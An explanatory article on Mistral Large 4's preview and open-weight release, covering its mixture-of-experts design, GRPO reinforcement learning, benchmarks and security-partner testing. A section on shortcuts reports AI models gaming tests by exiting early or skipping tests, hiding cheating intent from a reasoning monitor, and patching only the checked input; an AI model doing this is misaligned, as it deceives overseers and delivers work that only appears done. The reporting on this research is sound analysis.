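# How Mistral Large 4 changed between its preview and its open-weight release

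## Mistral Large 4 and its October 2026 preview

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from the French company Mistral AI. It reads text and images, writes text and code, and has roughly one trillion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Mistral put a preview online on 6 October 2026, continued training it, and on 29 October announced an improved final model whose parameters anyone can download. Mistral presents the final model as the best open model for coding and one of the strongest for defensive security work, which would place it level with or ahead of the leading Chinese models. Testing that claim requires comparing the preview with the final model, and both with their rivals.

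Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. The company has released open models since Mistral 7B came out later that year, but they have generally trailed the top American systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Lample is now chief scientist, and his team has grown from three researchers to about 300, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Franzen traces the model's nickname, Le Chonk (internet slang for a very fat cat), to June 2026, when people on Reddit and X invented an enormous Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat", complete with fake test results. The company then adopted the joke.

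### A trillion parameters, about a twentieth of them active

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. It writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each based on all the tokens before it. Providers charge for the tokens the model reads and writes, including any thinking it writes before it answers. Large 4 can take in up to a million tokens at once.

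Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Where a conventional layer has one large block of computation, a mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks, called "experts". Large 4 sends each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one (Maier 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*), so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a conventional model uses all of them.

In the standard form of this design, a token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*. A small network, the router, gives each of the 128 experts a score for that token. The layer then runs only the four experts with the highest scores, along with the shared expert, which processes every token. Finally it adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher, and passes the sum on:

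$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top 4}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i* and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. The next token may go to four different experts, and a token may go to different experts in the next layer.

The router and the experts learn together during training how to divide the work, and the router chooses experts again for each token. heise's *Mistral 3* (2025), an article on the model's predecessor, describes the relevant expert in a field answering each question. That description conveys why the design is faster and cheaper to run, but the word "expert" is a little misleading because nobody assigns the experts fields.

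Mistral's technical page for the model lists 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and a vision encoder of 1.6 billion, which converts images into a form the rest of the model can process. Some sources give 52 billion active parameters instead, including Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a third-party copy of the model with the figure in its name. Maier explains that the higher count includes the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end. The model therefore did not grow between the preview and the release, although coverage of the preview tends to say 49 billion and coverage of the release 52 billion.

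These figures also allow a rough estimate of how the parameters are divided. If all 128 selectable experts in a layer are the same size, the four used for each token hold 1/32 of the experts' parameters. For the model to have 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active, the selectable experts must then hold about 1,030 billion, of which about 32 billion are active for a given token. The remaining 20 billion or so are active for every token. They include the shared expert and the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

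Using only some of the experts for each token saves computation but not memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them must stay loaded. The whole model takes up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 525 gigabytes at 4 bits. Mistral therefore also offers a quantised version, which stores the parameters at lower precision. Stanciuc reports that this version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 processors, which is far beyond a home computer but within reach of a company or a ministry.

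### How Mistral trained it

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Franzen puts the number at 4,000, probably rounding up, and says the training took roughly two months. Two months on 3,800 GPUs comes to around 5.5 million GPU-hours. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster is in France, has a capacity of 10 megawatts, and is "a fraction of what all the competitors use". That comparison is hard to check because, as Franzen points out, competitors do not publish complete, comparable figures.

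Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, was also a mixture-of-experts model. It had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 GPUs. Large 4 has over 50% more parameters in total but does only about 20% more computation per token.

Models like this are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which for Large 4 spanned more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. This gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it good at following instructions or completing tasks. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. Mistral continued the reinforcement learning for about three weeks after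 the preview and attributes the final model's gains to that work.

Many of those gains concern agents. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools. It issues a command, such as one to run a program's tests, reads the output, and decides what to do next, until it finishes or gives up. Each step adds to the text the model has to process, so token use climbs quickly. Mistral's own chart of coding agents shows averages in the millions of tokens per task. Two agents that solve the same number of problems can therefore differ widely in cost.

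### What it means for the weights to be open

A model's weights are, for practical purposes, its parameters. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that receives requests from customers' software. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model.

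Mistral argues for open weights largely on the grounds that they give customers control, and a recent case lends this argument some support. Nolan recalls that in June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from customers for almost three weeks. Stock told Nolan that business continuity is the top request from customers in regulated industries, and that nobody can cut off access to weights once they are public. Public weights also limit what Mistral can do about misuse, because, as Maier observes, anyone who has them can train the safeguards out of the model.

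The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the MIT licence, lets anyone download, modify and commercially use the weights. However, a company needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer the model as a service.

### From the preview to the release

On 6 October Mistral opened what it called a public preview, available through its API, and promised the weights "by the end of the month". Nolan describes it as a limited preview for select partners. Both descriptions have a basis, because developers could try the model through the API, while security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities were to test the same model with fewer restrictions on what it would do.

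On the day of the preview, Franzen reported that Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, but it did not publish them that day. On 28 October, Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news site, still estimated a release around 31 October. Mistral announced the release on 29 October, two days later than Franzen had reported but within the deadline in its own post.

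Nolan and Stanciuc both reported on 29 October that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026) welcomed the model on the site's own blog the same day, and Maier, writing on 9 November, gives the same date for the weights. Launch-day articles are better evidence of when a model was announced than of when each file became available, so the main checkpoint (the full saved set of parameters) may have been uploaded somewhat later than the announcement, though nothing in these accounts suggests a long delay.

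### The rivals and the preview's reception

Most of the models against which Mistral measures itself are Chinese:

- **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** comes from DeepSeek. Mistral's charts for the final model use a version with the suffix "1017". If that is a date, as it appears to be, DeepSeek updated its model during the same three weeks in which Mistral was improving its own.
- **GLM-5.3** comes from Z.ai. Nolan writes that it previously had the reputation of being the best open model in the world. Mistral's documentation covers it too, alongside Mistral's own models.
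- **GLM-5.3 Flash**, also from Z.ai, is a separate model with its own results. On security tests in particular, the two GLM models score very differently.
- **Kimi K3** comes from Moonshot AI.
- **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** comes from Xiaomi, better known for its phones. It matters here mainly as a competitor in security work.

Western companies also make open models, though fewer. Reflection AI announced its Beam model the day before Mistral's preview, and Meta has Muse Spark Open.

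Many of the comparisons between these models come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models and publishes the results. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, combines several tests into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* (2026) groups these tests under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The coding group includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent carries out tasks in a computer terminal. The company also publishes a Coding Agent Index for software engineering and a Cyber Index for finding and fixing security flaws. Mistral cites all three indexes in its own publicity, so its claims are not always easy to separate from independent evidence. For the preview, Mistral published coding scores that Artificial Analysis had measured privately, before they appeared on the public index.

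Mistral's post of 6 October called the preview competitive with the strongest open models and well ahead of any from the United States or Europe. Independent testing supported the second claim better than the first. Three days later, Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It may have trailed DeepSeek only slightly, since Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis rated it roughly equal to V4.1 Flash.

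Artificial Analysis revised the Intelligence Index on 27 October, and Le Fil IA reports that the new version put the preview level with Muse Spark Open. The preview could fairly be described as the "strongest open model from outside China" in early October, but by the end of the month it shared that position on the index.

LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the expense of running the model its biggest flaw. According to Nolan, Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* (2026) defines this measure as the weighted average cost in dollars of one task from the Intelligence Index. It depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each, so a model with modest token prices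 can still be expensive if it generates long reasoning.

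## The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning

On the day of the release, Mistral wrote that "just three weeks" of additional reinforcement learning had moved Large 4 to the front of open-weight coding. It also reported large gains in defensive security. Pierre Stock gave Nolan the same explanation. Mistral added that gains "continue to accelerate, with no signs of saturation."

### What Mistral has disclosed

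Few details of the training are public. It lasted three weeks and mainly improved coding and security work, and Stanciuc reports that customer feedback guided it. Early testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added low and medium reasoning modes and made the high mode 50% more efficient. The company was therefore trying to get the model to solve more tasks while using fewer tokens on them. Those aims can conflict, since longer thinking often helps on hard problems.

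Mistral has not disclosed:

- the algorithm it used
- how many tasks the model trained on, where they came from, and how they divided between coding, security and everything else
- how many attempts the model made at each task
- how much computing power the extra training took
- how the automatic checks worked, and what Mistral did to find loopholes in them

It is also unclear whether the three weeks were one continuous run or several, and whether Mistral mixed in other kinds of training, such as having the model imitate good solutions.

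At the preview, Mistral promised to share its post-training methodology as it worked towards releasing the weights. The day after the release, the German site KIberblick reported in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that a detailed technical report was still to come. Mistral's record suggests that such a report may cover methods better than data. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data and quotes a Mistral help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." On the same page, Mistral describes its "training logic" as proprietary.

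Some of Mistral's rivals publish more about their training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists the model's reinforcement learning tasks by type, including about 25,000 for coding agents, and puts the cost of post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Similar figures for Large 4 would let outsiders judge whether three weeks was a large effort or a small one.

The three extra weeks of reinforcement learning could have used at most about 1.9 million GPU-hours, roughly a third of what the original two months of training used. That figure assumes all 3,800 of Mistral's GPUs worked on nothing else. The real number is almost certainly lower, because Mistral was serving the public preview from the same infrastructure.

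### From a task to a score

Reinforcement learning suits coding and some security work because a program, rather than a person, can often check the result. The loop below is the usual one for training coding agents, and Mistral's extra training probably followed a similar one.

1. **Set up a task.** The training system starts a sandbox, an isolated computer in which the model can run commands without affecting anything outside. It might contain a software project with a known bug and a written description of the problem.
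2. **Let the model try, several times.** The system starts, say, eight copies of the sandbox. In each, the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and decides when it has finished. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. **Check the result.** Software runs the project's tests on each edited copy, preferably including tests that the model has not seen.
4. **Score it.** In the simplest scheme an attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
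5. **Update the model.** The training software changes the weights slightly, so that the choices made in the better attempts become more likely and those made in the worse attempts less likely.

The loop then repeats with other tasks and the updated model.

A security task needs a more elaborate check. One example is fixing a memory-safety bug, an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such bugs are common in C and C++, and attackers can sometimes use them to take control of a machine. The model first has to produce an input that triggers the bug. The checker runs that input on a copy of the program built with a detector that halts it on any illegal memory access. If the program halts, the model has reproduced the bug. The model then writes a patch, and the checker rebuilds the program, tries the same input again, and runs the ordinary tests to see whether the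 patch broke anything.

Mistral reports results on CyberGym-E2E, which has this general form. Stanciuc describes the test as finding, reproducing and patching real memory-safety bugs. A company that wanted a better score on it, or a model better at the underlying work, would have good reason to build similar training tasks.

Mistral described its scoring rules in *Magistral*, a June 2025 paper about its first reasoning models, which learned from mathematics and competitive programming problems. An answer scored 0 if its format was wrong and 0.1 if it was right, and a correct solution added 0.9. For programming problems, the checker compiled the code and ran a sample of tests with limits on time and memory. Mistral subtracted up to 0.1 as answers approached the maximum length, and added 0.1 when the model reasoned and answered in the user's language. A length penalty is one way to make a model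 reason more briefly, but Mistral has not explained how it made Large 4's high mode more efficient.

### From scores to an update

The training software has to measure whether an attempt went better than expected, because a score of 1 means little by itself. Almost every attempt at an easy task earns a 1, while on a hard task a 1 may be the first success in a hundred tries.

Older methods trained a second model, a critic, to estimate what score to expect, which takes a lot of computation for very large models. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), by a team mostly from DeepSeek, proposed letting the model attempt the same task several times and using the group's average score as the expectation, which takes less computation. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing what to do. Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, a profile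 of the company for investors, confirms that the Magistral models used GRPO.

Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a task and they receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. With eight attempts, two of which succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.6, so a rare success pushes the model harder than a common one.

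Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. This assigns credit crudely, because it may reward useless detours in a successful attempt and penalize correct steps in one that fails only at its last command. The noise tends to average out over many attempts, since useful steps appear more often in the successful ones, but this can take a great many attempts when an agent takes hundreds of steps before it gets a single score.

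The next problem is how far to move. A model that changes a lot after one batch of attempts can easily get worse, since those attempts came from an earlier version of itself and are a poor guide to how a very different model would do. For each token, the software therefore compares the probability that the current model gives it with the probability the model gave it when it made the attempt:

$$\rho_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}$$

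Here $q$ is the task, $o_{i,t}$ is token *t* of attempt *i*, $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. Training then maximises the clipped objective

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

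in which $|o_i|$ is the length of attempt *i* and the clip function holds the ratio between two limits. For a token in a good attempt, the objective grows as the token becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. After that it stays flat, so the software gains nothing by pushing further on that batch. The lower limit does the same for tokens in bad attempts, which stop becoming less likely once the ratio falls to $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$.

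In Magistral, Mistral set the upper limit at 0.26 to 0.28, above the customary 0.2, to slow the loss of variety in the model's attempts. Under the customary limit, a token with a 1% probability can rise to only 1.2% in one round, while one that starts at 50% can rise to 60%. If common choices gain probability faster than rare ones for long enough, the model makes nearly the same attempt every time and has little left to learn from.

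Mistral also changed other parts of GRPO. It subtracted the group average from each score but scaled the results across a larger batch of attempts, whereas the original method divides by the spread within each group. It also dropped the original method's penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a safeguard that requires running a second copy of the model for comparison.

The Magistral system did not wait for slow attempts either. Some GPUs generated attempts, others updated the weights, and a separate set of programs checked the results. Whenever new weights were ready, the system loaded them into the generating GPUs without stopping their work, so a model could begin an answer with one set of weights and finish it with another. Not waiting would matter even more for coding agents, whose attempts vary widely in length.

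Mistral raised its Medium 3 model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, from about 27% to 74% using reinforcement learning alone.

### How much of this carries over to Large 4

Mistral probably used at least part of this recipe for Large 4, though this is an inference. The company had a working system, had published the details, and again described using GRPO in its 2026 paper on the smaller Ministral 3 models. It probably also changed something in the sixteen months after Magistral, particularly as Magistral's tasks were short problems with a single final answer and Large 4's were presumably long sessions with tools.

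The mixture-of-experts design gives Mistral another reason to have changed the recipe. Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after a single update to one of their mixture-of-experts models, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text were different. Since the probability of a token depends on which experts processed it, the ratio in the formula can jump about for reasons unrelated to learning, and training may collapse. Their remedy was to compute one ratio for the whole attempt:

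$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

This is the average change per token, so an odd jump at one token barely affects it. DeepSeek handled the same problem in V3.2 by recording which experts the model used during an attempt and forcing the same choice during the update. Large 4 has 128 experts per layer, so it would need a solution too. Mistral may have used one of these methods or developed its own.

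Mistral came closest to disclosing something about the system itself at the preview, when it wrote that Large 4 "uses the same training, customization, and RL environment" that it offers customers through Forge, its service for training and customising models. In reinforcement learning, "environment" often means a particular sandbox with its tasks and checks, but Mistral's sentence reads more naturally as a description of the surrounding software, which starts sandboxes, collects attempts, runs checks and updates weights. On that reading, Forge customers get this software but not the thousands of coding and security tasks that went into Large 4.

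The training system could still be very useful to customers. A bank with its own programming conventions could write tasks from its past software faults, use its existing tests as the checks, and continue training from the final model's weights. The bank would have to supply the tasks and checks itself, and that would be the hard part. Mistral benefits too, because if its researchers and customers use the same system, a fault that one group finds gets fixed for both. The company also writes that it worked closely with businesses in finance, manufacturing, shipping and other industries "to train ML4", though it does not explain whether they contributed tasks, data or only advice.

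### Why the tasks have to get harder

GRPO has an awkward property. When all the attempts at a task receive the same score, each one equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. It makes no difference whether they all succeeded or all failed. (Mistral's recipe for Magistral simply discarded such groups.)

How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that eight of them all score alike is

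$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

At a success rate of 50% this is under 1%, and nearly every group is useful. At 95% it is about 66%.

| Success rate on the task | Chance that all 8 attempts score alike | Average number of attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 70% or 30% | 6% | 8.5 |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 10 |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 24 |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 104 |

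A training task becomes less useful as the model gets better at it. If the preview solved a task half the time and the model solves it 95% of the time after a week of training, getting a useful group from that task takes three times as many attempts, and each attempt may involve an hour of running code. At 99%, it takes thirteen times as many. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 attempts lowers the share of groups in which every attempt succeeds from 66% to 44%, but it also doubles the computation per group.

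The average success rate over a collection of tasks can also mislead. A model can average 50% by always solving half the tasks and never solving the other half, and such a collection is useless for training. A collection's usefulness depends on how many of its tasks the model currently solves on some attempts but not others.

For Magistral, Mistral handled this by filtering the problems. Its researchers had an earlier model try each mathematics problem 16 times and discarded those it never solved and those it solved nearly every time. They trained a new model on the rest, then used that stronger model to filter the original collection again, which recovered hard problems the first model couldn't solve. As training went on, they moved to harder data and allowed longer answers. Three weeks of productive training on Large 4 would have required something similar, and probably a supply of new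 tasks, since filtering can only find hard problems already in the collection.

Another option for the hardest tasks is partial credit. A model that reproduces a bug but fails to patch it could earn half a point, so that a group of failed attempts would no longer all get the same score. Mistral tried a version of this for Magistral by rewarding programs in proportion to the tests they passed. The model learned from more of its attempts but ended up about two percentage points worse on a coding benchmark. A program can pass most of its tests with an entirely wrong approach, and partial credit rewards that approach. Giving credit for reproducing a bug seems safer, because reproducing it is a real achievement even without a patch.

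### Shortcuts, narrow gains and forgetting

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at getting high scores. Whether it also makes the model better at the job depends on how well the scores measure the job, and tests that programmers write for each other are often easy to pass without doing the job properly.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. The model found that it could end the program early with a code meaning "success", before all the tests had run. It also found a way to make the software skip the tests. These shortcuts spread across many tasks during training because they worked on nearly all of them and took less effort than solving the problem. The researchers could spot much of this by having a second model read the first one's reasoning. But when they penalised the model for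 reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

Security tasks have their own shortcuts. A model can "fix" a bug by deleting the feature that contains it, or by adding a line that rejects the one input the checker will try. The project's ordinary tests catch the first shortcut if they cover the feature. Catching the second requires testing other inputs that trigger the same bug. A careful developer would add both kinds of check and read a sample of the passing attempts, especially after a sudden jump in scores.

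*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated settings. The researchers had taught the model about possible cheats beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

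No published evidence shows that Large 4 learned to cheat, and some of Mistral's results are mild evidence that it didn't. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 requires the model to write changes that a project's maintainer would accept. In a blind comparison by Surge, human graders preferred Large 4's code to that of other open models. A model that had learned mainly to trick tests would probably do badly on both. But both results cover typical coding work and would not reveal occasional cheating on hard tasks.

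Security training can also make a model refuse less often. When the task is to trigger a bug in a sandbox, a model that declines scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. If some attempts in the group succeed, training makes declining less likely. The model could then become more willing to help with attacks unless the developer also trains it on requests it should refuse.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of tries. This suggests that training had made the models reliable at what they could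 already sometimes do and had closed off some rarer approaches. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), a paper from Nvidia, reported a different result. A small model trained for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks solved some problems that the original never solved, however often it tried.

The dispute matters less for developers using Large 4 than for the claim about saturation. An agent that fixes a bug on the first try is more useful to a developer than one that manages it once in a hundred tries, whether or not the ability is new. But if training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, the gains end once those abilities are reliable, whereas if it can add new ones, the gains may continue for as long as somebody can supply good tasks.

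A model can lose ability in areas that its training leaves out, though reinforcement learning seems to cause fairly little of this loss. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forgot less when they learned a new task through reinforcement learning than when they learned it by imitating examples, even if they became equally good at it. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts, so training strengthens what it already does and changes little else. Mistral saw something similar with Magistral, which kept its ability to work with images although it trained only on text. Training on mathematics also improved its coding, and training on coding improved its mathematics.

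The early results for Large 4 are less consistent. Its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose by 13 points, but Mistral's figure for the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which includes that test, was 49.8% for the preview and 48% for the final model. If both figures come from the same version of the index, the model must have become worse at another part of it. But they may well come from different versions, because Artificial Analysis measured the preview privately before it launched the public version of the index.

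### "No signs of saturation"

"Gains continue to accelerate" literally means that each week of training brought a larger improvement than the week before. Mistral may have internal measurements that show this, but it has published two scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0, 28% before the extra training and 41% after. Two scores cannot show acceleration because a curve through them could bend either way. Showing it would take at least three, and preferably a whole curve plotted against the amount of computation.

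Khatri and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough study of such curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they trained models with many variants of the method and found that performance followed an S-shape:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the performance at the start, $C$ is the computation spent so far, and $A$ is the ceiling that performance approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With a stable recipe, the researchers could fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, for runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some choices, such as the form of the objective, changed the ceiling, but many others only changed how quickly the model reached it. Their best recipe also dropped any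 task once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

These curves make both halves of Mistral's statement plausible but less impressive. With computation plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, as is usual, an S-curve gets steeper throughout its first half. A team in that half would see growing gains and no sign of saturation, even though the curve would later level off.

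An illustration with Mistral's numbers shows how much two points leave open. Assume that the extra training started at 28%, that $B$ is 1, and that the curve passes through 41% after three weeks. If the ceiling is 60%, doubling the extra training to six weeks would bring the model to about 46.5%. If the ceiling is 45%, six weeks would bring it to less than 43%. Both curves fit the published results perfectly, and they give opposite answers on whether another three weeks would be worth the money. (The ceilings are invented, and Khatri's team measured performance on problems like those in training, which tends to behave more regularly than a public benchmark.)

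There is some reason to lean towards the higher ceiling for coding. Higher scores on the test are possible, as Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Training is also most productive when a model's success rate is in the middle range, and a model that solves 41% of such tasks is closer to that range than one that solves 28%. If Mistral's training tasks are about as hard as those in the test, the model should now be learning more from each batch than it did in early October.

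The case is weaker for security. Mistral reported 82% for the preview on a test of reproducing and patching a vulnerability, and Stanciuc gives 79% for the final model on CyberGym-E2E, which appears to be the same test. These scores show no acceleration in the model's security work. At a success rate of around 80%, a training task of similar difficulty yields a useless group about one time in six, and that share grows quickly as the success rate rises. To keep improving, Mistral would need harder security tasks, which are slow to build because each requires a real bug, a working build of the old software and a check that the model cannot cheat.

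## Testing by developers, security companies and governments

Outsiders used the preview while Mistral trained the final model, though not all of them had the same access. On launch day, Franzen reported that developers, security leaders and government authorities would test the preview for roughly three weeks before the weights came out.

### Two kinds of access

Mistral opened the preview API to the public on 6 October. The model ran on Mistral's servers under the company's normal moderation. Mistral also promised "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. It described their work as red-teaming in real-world settings. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails or could be misused.

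The preview was public, and only the less moderated access was limited to selected partners. Mistral invited every reader of its announcement to try the model, and according to Maier the company later reported some misuse in live traffic, which suggests that vetted partners were not the only users. The limit on less moderated access explains why some accounts, including Nolan's, make the whole preview sound restricted. Slashdot's *Mistral Unveils New 'Le Chonk' AI Model* (2026), for example, describes a preview for developers, cybersecurity teams and governments ahead of a broader release.

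Users couldn't download the model during the public preview. On 9 October Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon", as the French site Le Recul pointed out.

Mistral has not explained what "reduced moderation" involved. A company can moderate a model with separate filters that check requests and answers, which it can switch off for a trusted customer. It can also train the model to refuse, in which case a less restricted version needs different weights or different instructions. Mistral's phrase "the same model" suggests that the difference was in the filters. However, Maier writes that the less moderated version is not part of the open release. If only the filters on Mistral's servers differed, there would be little to hold back, because downloaded weights don't include them, and anyone who downloads the model would already have roughly what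 the partners had. If the training differed, the public model refuses more than the partners' version did, at least until someone trains the refusals out.

Security teams have practical reasons to want models with fewer restrictions. Nolan recalls that OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing in July 2026. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but those models refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

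Developers on the ordinary API could find out whether the model refused legitimate work, wasted tokens or failed at everyday tasks. The less moderated version let partners test how much the model can do with few restrictions, but they would learn less about how well its safeguards work.

### What the security companies reported

The companies on record as testers are Booz Allen, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Rubrik and Zscaler. Booz Allen is a consulting firm that does much of its work for the American government. CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for intrusions, Cloudflare protects websites from attack, Rubrik backs up and restores company data, and Zscaler screens the traffic between employees and the internet.

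Mistral presented the testing as red-teaming on 6 October, but by the time of the release it was describing the work differently. On 29 October it wrote that it had worked with security vendors to test the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching". Testers run different experiments when they look for strengths than when they look for failures, and the public statements come from tests for strengths.

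Booz Allen's statement is the most specific. The firm ran Large 4 on an internal benchmark for analysing source code security and reported that the model matched other frontier models' recall in detecting vulnerabilities, with "a compelling cost curve". It also praised the option to customise the model and run it where a client's data has to stay, but that describes how well the product suits Booz Allen's business and isn't a test result.

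Recall is the share of the real flaws that a model finds. It takes no account of false alarms, which precision measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real flaws found}}{\text{all real flaws}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{real flaws found}}{\text{everything reported as a flaw}}$$

Two models with the same recall can therefore differ enormously in usefulness. In this invented example, both models examine code that contains 100 real flaws:

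| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 40 | 800 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 67% | 9% |

An engineer checking Model B's reports would go through eleven for each real flaw. Booz Allen's statement in the announcement leaves out the precision figures, the recall scores, the names of the other models and the number of flaws in the benchmark. The number of flaws affects what "match" means. If the benchmark had 100 flaws and each model found about 80, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points between two equally good models, so a tie could also hide a real difference of several points.

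If Booz Allen kept its test cases private, its benchmark has one advantage over public ones, because Mistral could not have trained on the cases, even by accident. The result is decent evidence that Large 4 can find flaws in unfamiliar code, but poor evidence of how it ranks against any particular rival.

CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Rubrik and Zscaler do not appear to have published scores, descriptions of their tests or accounts of what went wrong, so their support is best read as endorsement. It is still some evidence that Large 4 is useful, since a security company risks embarrassment by backing a useless model, but it doesn't help anyone choose between Large 4 and DeepSeek.

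In July, well before the preview, CrowdStrike (2026) also announced that it had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance as an inaugural partner, on the premise that defenders need open models and shared tools. CrowdStrike is not tied to Mistral, though. Its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the company evaluated that closed model in April as a founding member of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security coalition. CrowdStrike is unusually well placed to compare the two models because it has worked with both, and a comparison would be much more useful than another endorsement.

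LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported on 30 October that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, planned to test the model in depth after the release.

### Customers attacking their own applications

Some customers were already using Large 4 for automated penetration testing when the weights came out, according to Stanciuc. In penetration testing, an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. These customers run specialised agents that probe their applications for ways in and report what they find.

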